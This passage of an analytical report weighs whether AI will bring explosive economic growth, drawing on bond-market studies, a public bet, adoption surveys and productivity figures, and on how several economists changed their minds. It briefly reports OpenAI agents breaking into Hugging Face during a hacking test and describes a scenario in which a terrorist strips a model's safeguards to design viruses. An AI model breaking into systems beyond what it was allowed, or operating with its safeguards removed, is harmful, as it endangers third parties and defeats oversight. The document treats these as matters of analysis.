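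Even if they have, low rates are compatible with a fair amount of worry. The table assumes that investors are certain. If they instead give 10% growth a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expect 2%, the rate on a 30-year loan under the rule is about 3.3%, not 11%, because lenders care most about the futures in which they will need the money. If they give 10% growth an even chance, the rate is about 5%. A 10% chance of extinction within those 30 years, with ordinary growth, adds only about a third of a percentage point. The concerned participants in the 2023 persuasion study put the risk of catastrophe at 20% by 2100, or about 0.3% a year. An effect that small would be very hard to find among the other things that move interest rates. The test works much better against someone who is nearly sure of a boom or a disaster.

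Economists also dispute whether the rule works in practice. Andrews and Farboodi report that earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and interest rates, but that later work by Chow and colleagues found higher medium-term rates in countries with higher actual and expected growth. A critic in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI will make new medicines available in 2040 that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them.

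Another objection is that the people who get rich from AI may not be the people who set interest rates on safe bonds. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If a model like that is right, low rates are not evidence against explosive growth.

Companies' spending on AI suggests higher expected growth than low interest rates do. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (2026) that big technology firms' AI spending, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. The managers who approve that spending may be more optimistic than the people who buy government bonds.

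### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in interest rates rather than their level. They measured how yields on American government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. Under the rule, yields should rise if each release made investors expect faster growth or more danger.

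Bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. Yields usually started to fall before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

Bond yields can move for many other reasons in six weeks, so the two economists compared the changes around the real release dates with those around 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years. After they adjusted for having tested many bonds, a result as extreme as theirs had about a 4% probability of arising by chance over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% over a window of 30. They then split the releases by whether the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier, as it did for 17 releases, or later, as it did for the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases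 that seemed to signal faster AI progress. For those releases, the probability of a chance result was under 1% over the shorter window and about 4% over the longer one.

No single release accounts for the result, although it can lose statistical significance without certain pairs or trios of releases. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price.

In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 percentage points. Cowen might like the second reading, since it would mean that investors become less afraid of AI as they see more of it. But that reading can't fully explain the bond prices, because it implies that ordinary and inflation-protected bonds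 would be affected alike, and their prices also moved relative to each other.

Neither reading looks believable once you add up the effects of the releases. Thirty average releases would cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, from the usual 2% to about 0.5%. Or they would cut the expected yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 3 points, so investors' initial estimate would have to have been at least that high. News between releases may have pushed the other way, but Björkegren found the same difficulty in the first version of the study. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), he calculates that, by that version's estimates, the 2023–24 releases alone would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points, when the average yield was about 4.25%.

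Other explanations for the fall in yields don't require investors to expect slower growth. AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. According to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points, if markets fully priced it in. An extra half a percentage point, which is Cowen's guess for AI, would leave the debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. Yields could therefore have fallen because investors expect modest gains, as Cowen does.

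Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. Based on the study, I think bond investors probably pay attention to AI progress, which weakens the excuse that they haven't thought about it. We can learn very little from it about whether they expect 2.5% growth or 15%, and even less about whether they are afraid.

### A bet on 15% growth

A direct bet avoids most of these problems because both sides agree in advance on what they are betting about. On 14 August 2026 the economist Ben Moll proposed one on X, and the parties settled the terms over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is the version they signed off on.

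| | Fast growth | No fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Who | William MacAskill ($10,000), Samuel Albanie ($25,000), Tom Cohen ($25,000) | Ben Moll ($40,000), Andrew Ho ($200,000) |
| Total stake | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Wins if | American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033 | This never happens |

The previous peak means the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. The fast side wins as soon as the official figures show a qualifying quarter. Otherwise it loses in early 2034, when the government publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the parties' reputations. MacAskill, a philosopher who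 helped found effective altruism, won't take cash if he wins, so Moll would give $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk.

At four-to-one odds, the fast side should accept the bet only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%, and Moll's side should accept only if it thinks that chance is below 20%. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog with Cowen, says he would side with Moll. He likes to call a bet a tax on bullshit, but he writes that neither side is bullshitting here.

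Moll set out his reasons in September with Alex Imas, who isn't a party to the bet. They first ask readers how much richer they expect to be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich by then would take growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

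They accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they say that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, rather than on human company, land or anything else that machines can't fully produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
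4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

They think people in the AI industry expect too much because those people extrapolate from what they see around them, and perhaps because they want their expectations to be true or like the elegant mathematics.

The list is useful for seeing what could prevent double-digit growth, but it may overstate how unlikely that growth is. The assumptions aren't independent, since AI good enough to do all research could probably automate much of the rest of the economy too. The fifth may not be necessary, because in the simple task model, going from 20% to 90% automation in 20 years would add about 16 points to annual growth without automated research. That pace of automation is extremely fast, though, and I expect Moll and Imas's first two assumptions are the most likely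 to fail.

The fourth assumption concerns damage from AI, which Moll and Imas list among the things that could keep growth low. Someone could therefore forecast slow growth partly because they think AI is dangerous, whereas in this dispute the people who expect slow growth are supposed to be less worried about AI.

Moll's side would still win the bet if American output per person grew by 12% a year until 2033, even though that rate is far above his baseline and within the range that Amodei suggests. A win for Moll also wouldn't show whether Cowen's figure of 2.5% was right.

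The bet also can't settle the disagreement about catastrophe. Yudkowsky could sensibly take Moll's side, since he expects growth to stay on trend until AI kills everyone. But a risk of extinction can also be a reason to bet on fast growth, because the loser won't have to pay if everyone is dead. Two people who agree about growth can therefore have reason to take opposite sides. Suppose both see an 18% chance of a qualifying boom. One sees no risk of extinction before the bet settles, and should expect to lose 10 cents on every dollar staked on fast growth (0.18 × $4 − 0.82 × $1). The other puts that risk at 20%, which lowers the chance of having to pay to 62%, so the same bet gains 10 cents per dollar on average.

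## The record of adoption and capability so far

The bet on 15% growth may not be settled until 2034, but both sides have made claims about speed that can already be checked against events. Those who expect slow diffusion usually argue from the history of older machines. Jason Crawford did this after the movement's 2024 conference, where he heard Cowen and Patel discuss how soon AI would change the economy. He took Cowen's side in his Roots of Progress newsletter.

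### Steam, horses and electric motors

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Crawford imagines someone who saw at once that engines would power factories, ships and carriages, and that horses would become obsolete. This person would have been right, yet farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories, and steamships and locomotives took about a hundred years to appear.

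Most of the delay came from faults in the engine. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suits a pump but not a grindstone, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water upstream and let it turn a water wheel on the way down. The engine also burned so much coal that it paid only where coal was cheap, such as at a mine. Even James Watt's much better engine was too heavy for a locomotive. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil, and tractors became common only after the internal combustion engine arrived.

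Railways at first increased the demand for horses. Trains carried goods over long distances but not from the station to the farm, so more rail freight meant more work for horse-drawn carts. An 1860 agricultural census noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". This is another form of the weak-link argument, since making one part of a journey cheaper raised the value of the part that hadn't improved.

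Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories because owners had to redesign the whole factory to gain much from them. Replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor helped little. The gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines to follow the flow of work instead of lining them up along a central shaft.

Steam spread slowly in large part because engines improved slowly. That makes it a poor precedent for Cowen, who accepts that AI's capabilities are improving fast. The electric motor is a better precedent, because factories took decades to reorganize around a machine that already worked.

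Most of the problems Crawford listed for AI in 2024 resembled the faults of the early steam engine. AI was unreliable, had little memory and could hardly plan or check facts, though he expected developers to fix all this in time. He also considers sustained double-digit growth a reasonable possibility in an "intelligence age", because growth rose from a few hundredths of a percent in the stone age to fractions of a percent in the agricultural age and single digits in the industrial age. But he expects the transition to take decades.

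Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion but pays less attention to the AI systems themselves. His Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* classes AI as a general-purpose technology (GPT), meaning one with uses throughout the economy. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect, because firms had to change how they worked and invest in whatever else the new technology required. During the dot-com boom, enthusiasts told economists who made this point that they "didn't get it", and Hanson thinks the economists were basically right. He counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and excitement about automation rose together and then fell, with the current one due to end soon. Swept up in an earlier cycle, he left graduate school in 1984 to work on AI.

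Hanson says he isn't following the technical details this time and doesn't need to. His forecast would therefore be the same for a mediocre chatbot as for a machine that could do every job. That protects him from hype, but it also means he couldn't count any advance in AI capability as evidence that this technology is different. He does name GDP growth and the share of people in the workforce as statistics that could change his mind.

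### A technology that can help with its own adoption

Hanson quotes the management researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to have its effects sooner than steam or electricity did because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that firms need much more than this to get value from AI, and that many have struggled to do so. The history of electrification supports him, since delivering the motors wasn't what slowed it.

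A better reply, which Second Thoughts attributes to people who expect fast change, is that AI might adapt itself to the job. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's old database and draft new procedures and staff training. Firms that adopt AI early might also outcompete the rest, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws.

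This would shorten part of the delay, but AI can't settle which manager loses a department or take legal responsibility when a new procedure goes wrong. Competition is also weakest where Cowen expects the most delay, because a start-up can't easily put a state university or a public hospital out of business.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who expect AI's effects to take decades, argue that slow adoption also slows capability. In their account, an invention has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organizations and laws have to change around it. Developers need what they learn from the later steps to make progress on the earlier ones. The program AlphaZero took three hours of playing against itself to play chess better than any human, while self-driving cars have taken two decades because engineers have to test them on real roads. A tool for detecting sepsis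 did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If most useful work is more like driving than chess, AI's capabilities can't get far ahead of its adoption.

### Capability since 2023

Two measures of AI capability have risen quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many standard tests into one score (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*; *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The testing organization METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026; *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

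| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 125.8 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| METR's task length | 3.5 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | At least 16 hours (an early Claude Mythos Preview, March) |

Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen steadily by roughly 15 points a year, which is rapid but not explosive. The task length METR measures doubled about every three months between 2024 and January 2026, and later estimates by other organizations are closer to four months.

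Both measures have limits. A point on Epoch's index has no fixed economic meaning, so nobody can translate the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra into hours saved or goods produced. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its figures are based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can no longer show whether the trend is continuing.

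Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that the easier a task is to test, the less it resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law far more than the skills a lawyer needs to work with clients.

Even so, the record counts against the strongest version of their claim, that each advance in AI has to wait for wide adoption of the one before. AI kept improving at a steady pace while most firms didn't use it. Advances in medicine or driving may still have to wait. Software is closer to AlphaZero's situation, because a computer can run a program and check within seconds whether it works.

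### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to 200,000 firms at a time, out of a panel of 1.2 million. The programmer Willison (2026) charted the answers by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and between 7% and 13% said they did, depending on their size. In November 2025, it began asking about AI use in any business function. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Much of the jump from 2025 comes from the new question, so Willison marks the two series as not comparable.

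The share of firms of all sizes using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Other surveys find far higher rates. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of 2,473 small businesses do, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But all of them had gone through the bank's own training programme, so they are probably more ambitious than most small businesses.

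The surveys differ less on how deeply firms use AI. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten report no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Only 15% of the small businesses Goldman Sachs surveyed have fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84% of those that use it haven't changed their workforce because of it.

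Large companies are adopting AI faster. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out several steps of work by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that report any effect on operating profit is still 37%. That fits the history of the electric motor, which factory owners bought years before they rearranged their factories. It would also fit a technology that isn't very profitable, and a survey of profits can't show which explanation is right.

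Low adoption figures don't rule out serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, as METR reported in August. The break-in didn't depend on any business having adopted the agents.

### From code to GDP

AI has improved a great deal at programming, so software is a good test of what happens when one task gets much easier. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

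Taken at face value, the two figures mean that programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of that work may have made the releases better. But people still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to ship it, and users don't have more time to try new programs. If AI could also do the deciding, testing and approving, that bottleneck might disappear, but the limit on users' time probably wouldn't.

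American output grew by about 2.3% over the four quarters ending in the third quarter of 2026. Growth was fastest in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter and 2.5% in the first, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026.

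Quarterly figures also change a good deal after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4%, then revised it to 0.7%, 0.5% and 0.2%. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.4% at first to 4.3%. Software led the increase in estimated investment, mainly because statisticians had revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). When statisticians lower their estimate of a price, the same spending counts as more output. An AI effect of half a percentage point, Cowen's guess, would be impossible to detect in a single quarter.

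Brown attributes part of the upward revision to the construction of AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to investment whether or not anyone later makes good use of its AI, so rapid growth during the construction boom wouldn't show that AI makes the rest of the economy more productive.

Output per hour of work measures that better, although a temporary boom can raise it too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for American businesses outside farming.

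| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity has grown 0.7 points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, a larger increase than Cowen expects from AI. But 2019 was three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the faster rate only matches the average since 1947. Growth was fastest in 2024 and has since slowed, while more firms have adopted AI. These figures predate the upward revision to GDP, which could add roughly 0.3 points to the last row. The Bureau planned to publish updated figures on 8 December.

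The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Those gains equal about half a percentage point and a quarter of a point a year, the top and bottom of the range Cowen gave in 2023.

### The same numbers under two theories

Cowen predicted rapid progress in AI capability and modest economic growth, and so far he has been right. This should count as evidence against the view that growth would take off as soon as AI could do a day's programming. It is much weaker evidence against the view that growth will accelerate later, because models of later acceleration produce the same early figures.

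The task model illustrates this. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, AI does half a percent of the economy's tasks at no cost, and this share doubles every two years. As before, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Years | Share of tasks AI does at the end | Extra growth a year, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 3–4 | 2% | 0.7 |
| 5–6 | 4% | 1.5 |
| 7–8 | 8% | 3.1 |
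| 9–10 | 16% | 6.7 |
| 11–12 | 32% | 16 |

Over the first four years, AI adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, as Cowen expects. By the eleventh year, AI alone adds more than Amodei's highest forecast for total growth. An economist who looked only at GDP in year four couldn't tell whether growth would stay near Cowen's forecast or rise past Amodei's.

The assumed pace is plausible. The share of firms that the Census Bureau counts as using AI would also double in a little over two years if it kept growing as it did in 2026. But a firm counts if it uses a chatbot to edit a single email, and new technologies usually take over the easy tasks first. If automation stopped at 4% of tasks, the extra growth would disappear after the sixth year and Cowen would have been right. The two sides therefore disagree about whether automation will continue, which the figures up to 2026 can hardly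 settle.

### Readings that would separate them

Growth in any one year matters less than whether AI's contribution keeps doubling. In the example, total growth would reach about 5% by the seventh year. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, while in their slow one it stays between 2% and 2.5% for decades. Several years of 5% growth, excluding data-centre construction, would be very hard to reconcile with Cowen's forecast. Growth of 2.5% in 2030 would be strong evidence against the fast scenario if AI had kept improving, but weak evidence if its capabilities had stalled.

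Data on physical work may give an earlier signal. Productivity in American manufacturing rose by only 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, on a somewhat different measure from the one for business as a whole. If capable robots arrive by around 2030, as Bayesian Investor expects, that growth rate should climb steeply within a few years. It should stay low if robots lag far behind software.

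Hanson's other statistic, participation in the workforce, would show whether AI was replacing people or only helping them. Hours worked in American business outside farming rose by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter, so there's no sign yet of mass replacement. But the share of output that goes to workers fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could cause that, but so could other things that raise profits faster than pay. The share would have to keep falling as firms automated more before it was much evidence of AI's effect.

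Repeating the study by Demirer and colleagues every year would be the most direct test of whether AI can reorganize work by itself. If AI agents learn to test software, get it approved and find customers for it, software releases should begin to catch up with coding. If releases keep lagging while agents improve at everything METR can measure, the delay probably comes from organizations and their customers, as Cowen thinks.

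## People who changed their minds or do not fit

Growth figures may not separate the two sides for years, but some people in the dispute have already changed their minds, and others hold combinations of views that their beliefs about speed alone wouldn't predict. The economist Noah Smith has done both and has explained himself at length. His blog, Noahpinion, has about 441,000 subscribers (Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*). He shares the progress movement's dislike of stagnation, and wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025) that a species too afraid of existential risk to invent anything would be choosing to "remain mere animals".

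### What Noah Smith got wrong

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith retells the argument he made in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. He had listed the ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide, killer robots and environmental collapse, and asked how a language model could cause any of them. He reasoned that because it could only talk, it would have to persuade people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or teach someone how to destroy humanity, for instance by training bioterrorists. He concluded that language models were not yet the kind of AI that could threaten the human race.

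He still thinks this was right about chatbots. He says his mistake was forgetting that computer code is also a language. It's an easier one for AI to learn, because a computer can check whether the code works. Once a model can write and run programs by itself, it can act without persuading anybody.

In December 2025, Smith was "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He revised that view two months later in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026), where he compared humanity's position to sleeping next to a tiger. He predicted that AI would overtake human intelligence within a couple of years, if it hadn't already, and pointed to the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete and the enormous sums going into computing power.

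When readers asked why Smith sounded so gloomy, he replied that his pet rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood. This gives some support to those who explain the dispute by temperament, but Smith used his mood to explain only his tone about humanity losing its place as the cleverest species, a loss he had always expected. He said his fear of AI killing people had grown for other reasons.

He considers three ways it could happen. An AI that wanted to do without people would need to control mines, chip factories, data centres and robot manufacturing. He thinks that is years away because robots are still rudimentary, which extends the weak-link argument from GDP to conquest.

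The second danger is famine. Farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, which AI will soon write. If that software stopped working, people would begin to starve within weeks, and there might be few programmers left who could repair it. Smith cites a randomized trial by Anthropic in which developers who learned a new programming tool with AI's help scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who coded by hand. But he expects competing AI companies to survive, so people could probably use one AI to fix what another had broken.

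Engineered viruses worry Smith most. In his scenario, a terrorist removes the safeguards from a capable AI, has it design a large set of lethal viruses, and uses it to hack into automated laboratories to make them. He cites a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, though, and Smith says he is no expert in biology. He put the scenario to an AI model and got the answer that designers still need to test new viruses in experiments and that one or a few dangerous pathogens were more realistic than a hundred.

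Smith's fear centers on economic competition, which he expects to push people out of any work where data is plentiful, results are easy to check and nothing physical gets in the way. He expects laboratories that keep a human in charge to lose to those that don't. His scenario therefore needs fast diffusion, but only in a few fields. In the simple task model with an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1% of the economy's tasks would produce a one-time gain in output of about 1.4%. Virology accounts for far less than 1% of tasks, so nobody would see its automation in the GDP figures.

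This is why Smith can worry more without expecting faster growth. In a roundup that Asia Times reposted, he wrote that no one really knows what AI will do to growth. In mid-2026, in *Roundup #84*, he described a study in which firms that began using generative AI hired more people, including at entry level. He concluded that AI was so far behaving "pretty much like a normal technology". In September 2026, he said he leaned towards economists' measured forecasts of growth.

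### The genie before the god

Smith told Shapira he now saw about a 10% chance that people using AI agents, or agents that misread an instruction, would cause extinction or the collapse of civilization. In December, he had put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and he thought he might have put the risk of collapse at 1%.

Smith's 10% estimate is rough. He asked several AI models, which first gave about 1.5%, and "badgered" them until they reached 10%. He also remembered a 2023 study in which forecasters' estimates clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that society should act as if the second cluster was right. When Shapira asked what his estimate would have been a year earlier, Smith first said it would probably also have been about 10%. He then explained that he would have said so if he had known what agents would be like, and agreed that his estimate had risen tenfold.

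Faster progress in AI capability alone can't easily explain a tenfold rise in Smith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If he already gave such capable AI an even chance of arriving, becoming certain of it would only have doubled his estimate. The rest would have to come from a higher estimate of the risk once such AI exists. This fits what he told Shapira, which was that he had never thought capable agents were impossible, but had expected them to have more of a will of their own.

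He describes AI as passing through three stages: chatbot, genie and god. A genie is extremely powerful and does whatever its owner wishes. A god has its own purposes, and he sees little reason why they should include killing everyone. He considers a genie more dangerous because some humans want terrible things. He had assumed that as AI grew more powerful it would start to refuse or misbehave, which would warn people and make it less useful to a murderer. Agents that stick to a human's goal for hours convinced him that AI could stay obedient for much longer as it grows more powerful.

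On this view, slower progress could increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the genie stage carries a 1% risk each year. If it lasts ten years, the total risk is about 10%, and if it lasts twenty, about 18%. Slower progress would help only if people used the extra years to reduce the yearly risk. Smith thinks they often do, citing the large cuts in nuclear arsenals after the Cold War's peak. But he thinks societies usually act only after a smaller disaster has frightened them.

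Smith therefore finds it reassuring when AI misbehaves. An AI that disobeys people may refuse to help a terrorist, and its misbehavior gives society an early warning. By this reasoning, the Hugging Face break-in should have made Smith less worried, but it should have made Jason Crawford more worried, according to a test he once set himself. Two people can agree on what happened and how capable the agents were, yet one can become more worried and the other less.

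Smith's estimate does depend partly on his values. He thinks humanity will inevitably lose control to something cleverer, and he can imagine being content with that if the AIs protect people. He excludes this outcome from his 10%. Under this report's definition, a permanent loss of control is a catastrophe, so his estimate would be far higher. Someone who shared all his forecasts but cared more about human self-government would call himself a doomer.

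### Slow growth and serious danger

Smith found support for his genie in a conversation with the growth theorist Charles "Chad" Jones. According to Smith's account in Shapira, Jones used to think that the very good and very bad effects of AI would arrive together, but now expects the bad ones first. His forecast of decades of slow growth therefore doesn't reassure him.

Anthropic hired Jones in mid-2026. This is weak evidence of how much he fears AI, since someone could join an AI company out of either enthusiasm or alarm. InfoSanPedro's *Riesgo de extinción a cambio de vivir mucho mejor*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes him as markedly optimistic about AI's potential. The news coverage drew new attention to his 2023 result that, with log utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction could be worth accepting. InfoSanPedro explained that this was a theoretical exercise, not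 a forecast.

Smith admires Jones but called this a bad argument. Jones gives extinction a utility of zero. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, so Smith says the calculation treats extinction as no worse than living forever at some baseline level of consumption. He would prefer economists to add a constant to the utility function and estimate it from the risks people actually take.

I think Smith is mistaken about this, because Jones's formula already contains such a constant. It comes from the official value of a life and puts an average American's utility at about 6. Under log utility, life would be no better than death only if consumption fell to e^(−6) of today's average, or about $100 a year. Smith's other objection is stronger. People who would risk their own lives for a large reward might refuse a gamble that also risked their families and everyone else, and data on individual risk-taking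 can't measure that reluctance.

So two economists who both doubt that growth will explode and take the danger seriously can still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama now shares their doubt and their concern. In September 2026 he changed his mind and began to take the danger more seriously, but he still rejects forecasts of 10% growth.

*FP! Week In Review #41*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, accepts that superintelligence could happen, and "sooner rather than later", but objects to the economics of the AI 2040 scenario. In that scenario, American output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter suggests that if a scenario depends on one absurd premise, readers might reasonably treat all of it as absurd.

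Here disbelief in fast growth does lead someone to discount a wider story about AI. The inference is weak, because a scenario can be badly wrong about GDP and still be right about whether people can control AI. Smith also expects rapid gains in capability and modest growth, yet is still worried.

### Explosive growth without doom

Tamay Besiroglu, who argued for explosive growth in the debate with Matt Clancy, is the reverse case. In 2025 he founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, his co-author on explosive growth. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs, and its declared aim is to automate the whole economy.

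The founders have given two main reasons for going ahead. They say stories about AI killing everyone are unfalsifiable, meaning no observation short of the end of the world would count for or against them. They also say full automation will come no matter who builds it, so the only real choice is whether to speed it up.

The first reason resembles Cowen's complaint that people worried about AI haven't produced a model, although Cowen and the founders disagree enormously about growth. It has some force against Yudkowsky, who forecasts a world that looks ordinary until the last day. It is weaker against Smith's virus scenario, because laboratories can test whether AI helps people with dangerous biology. The second reason doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is, since something can be both inevitable and fatal. All three founders also stand to gain if companies want more automation, which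 might make them slow to see its dangers, but they may equally have chosen this business because they had already concluded it was safe.

Other people who expect very fast growth, including two leaders of Anthropic, are worried, as the speed explanation predicts. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in an essay quoted by InfoSanPedro that most people underestimate both AI's benefits and its risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said in Bangkok in October 2026 that the technological singularity had begun. He described a scenario in which American output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 and warned that the same systems could help people make biological and cyber weapons. He thinks governments have only a few years to prepare, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*.

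Clark's growth forecast is vaguer than the headlines about it. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that the $44 trillion figure is the most extreme of three scenarios from Anthropic's economists and "not a prediction". Growth reaches 15% a year in that scenario, but only if AI does nearly all knowledge work and businesses adopt it very rapidly. In the modest scenario, output rises from today's $30.8 trillion to $34.1 trillion. That is growth of about 2.6% a year, close to what Cowen expects. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Clark says only that AI "might" bring growth far above trend, possibly along with a jump in unemployment.

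### Trusting the people who were right

Dylan Matthews went to his first large effective altruism conference in 2015, as a journalist for Vox. He had thought of the movement as people who paid for bed nets and campaigned on behalf of caged hens, and he was surprised to find everyone talking about AI. He wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

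Matthews had reasoned, in part, that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. This is close to Cowen's argument from market prices. Matthews has since concluded that respectable institutions are worse at prediction than he thought, or less interested in it. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He still thinks such speculation often goes wrong, but says it worked "shockingly well" in this case.

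His view of growth has shifted only a little. In 2015 he would have dismissed a forecast of 30% a year outright, and now he is extremely sceptical of one. He gives no probability of catastrophe and says his mistake wasn't that he failed to adopt any particular person's estimate of the danger. The biggest change is in whom he trusts. Several people he met in 2015 went on to do important work in AI, and people from the same circles later made good short-term forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely total at $650–700 billion.

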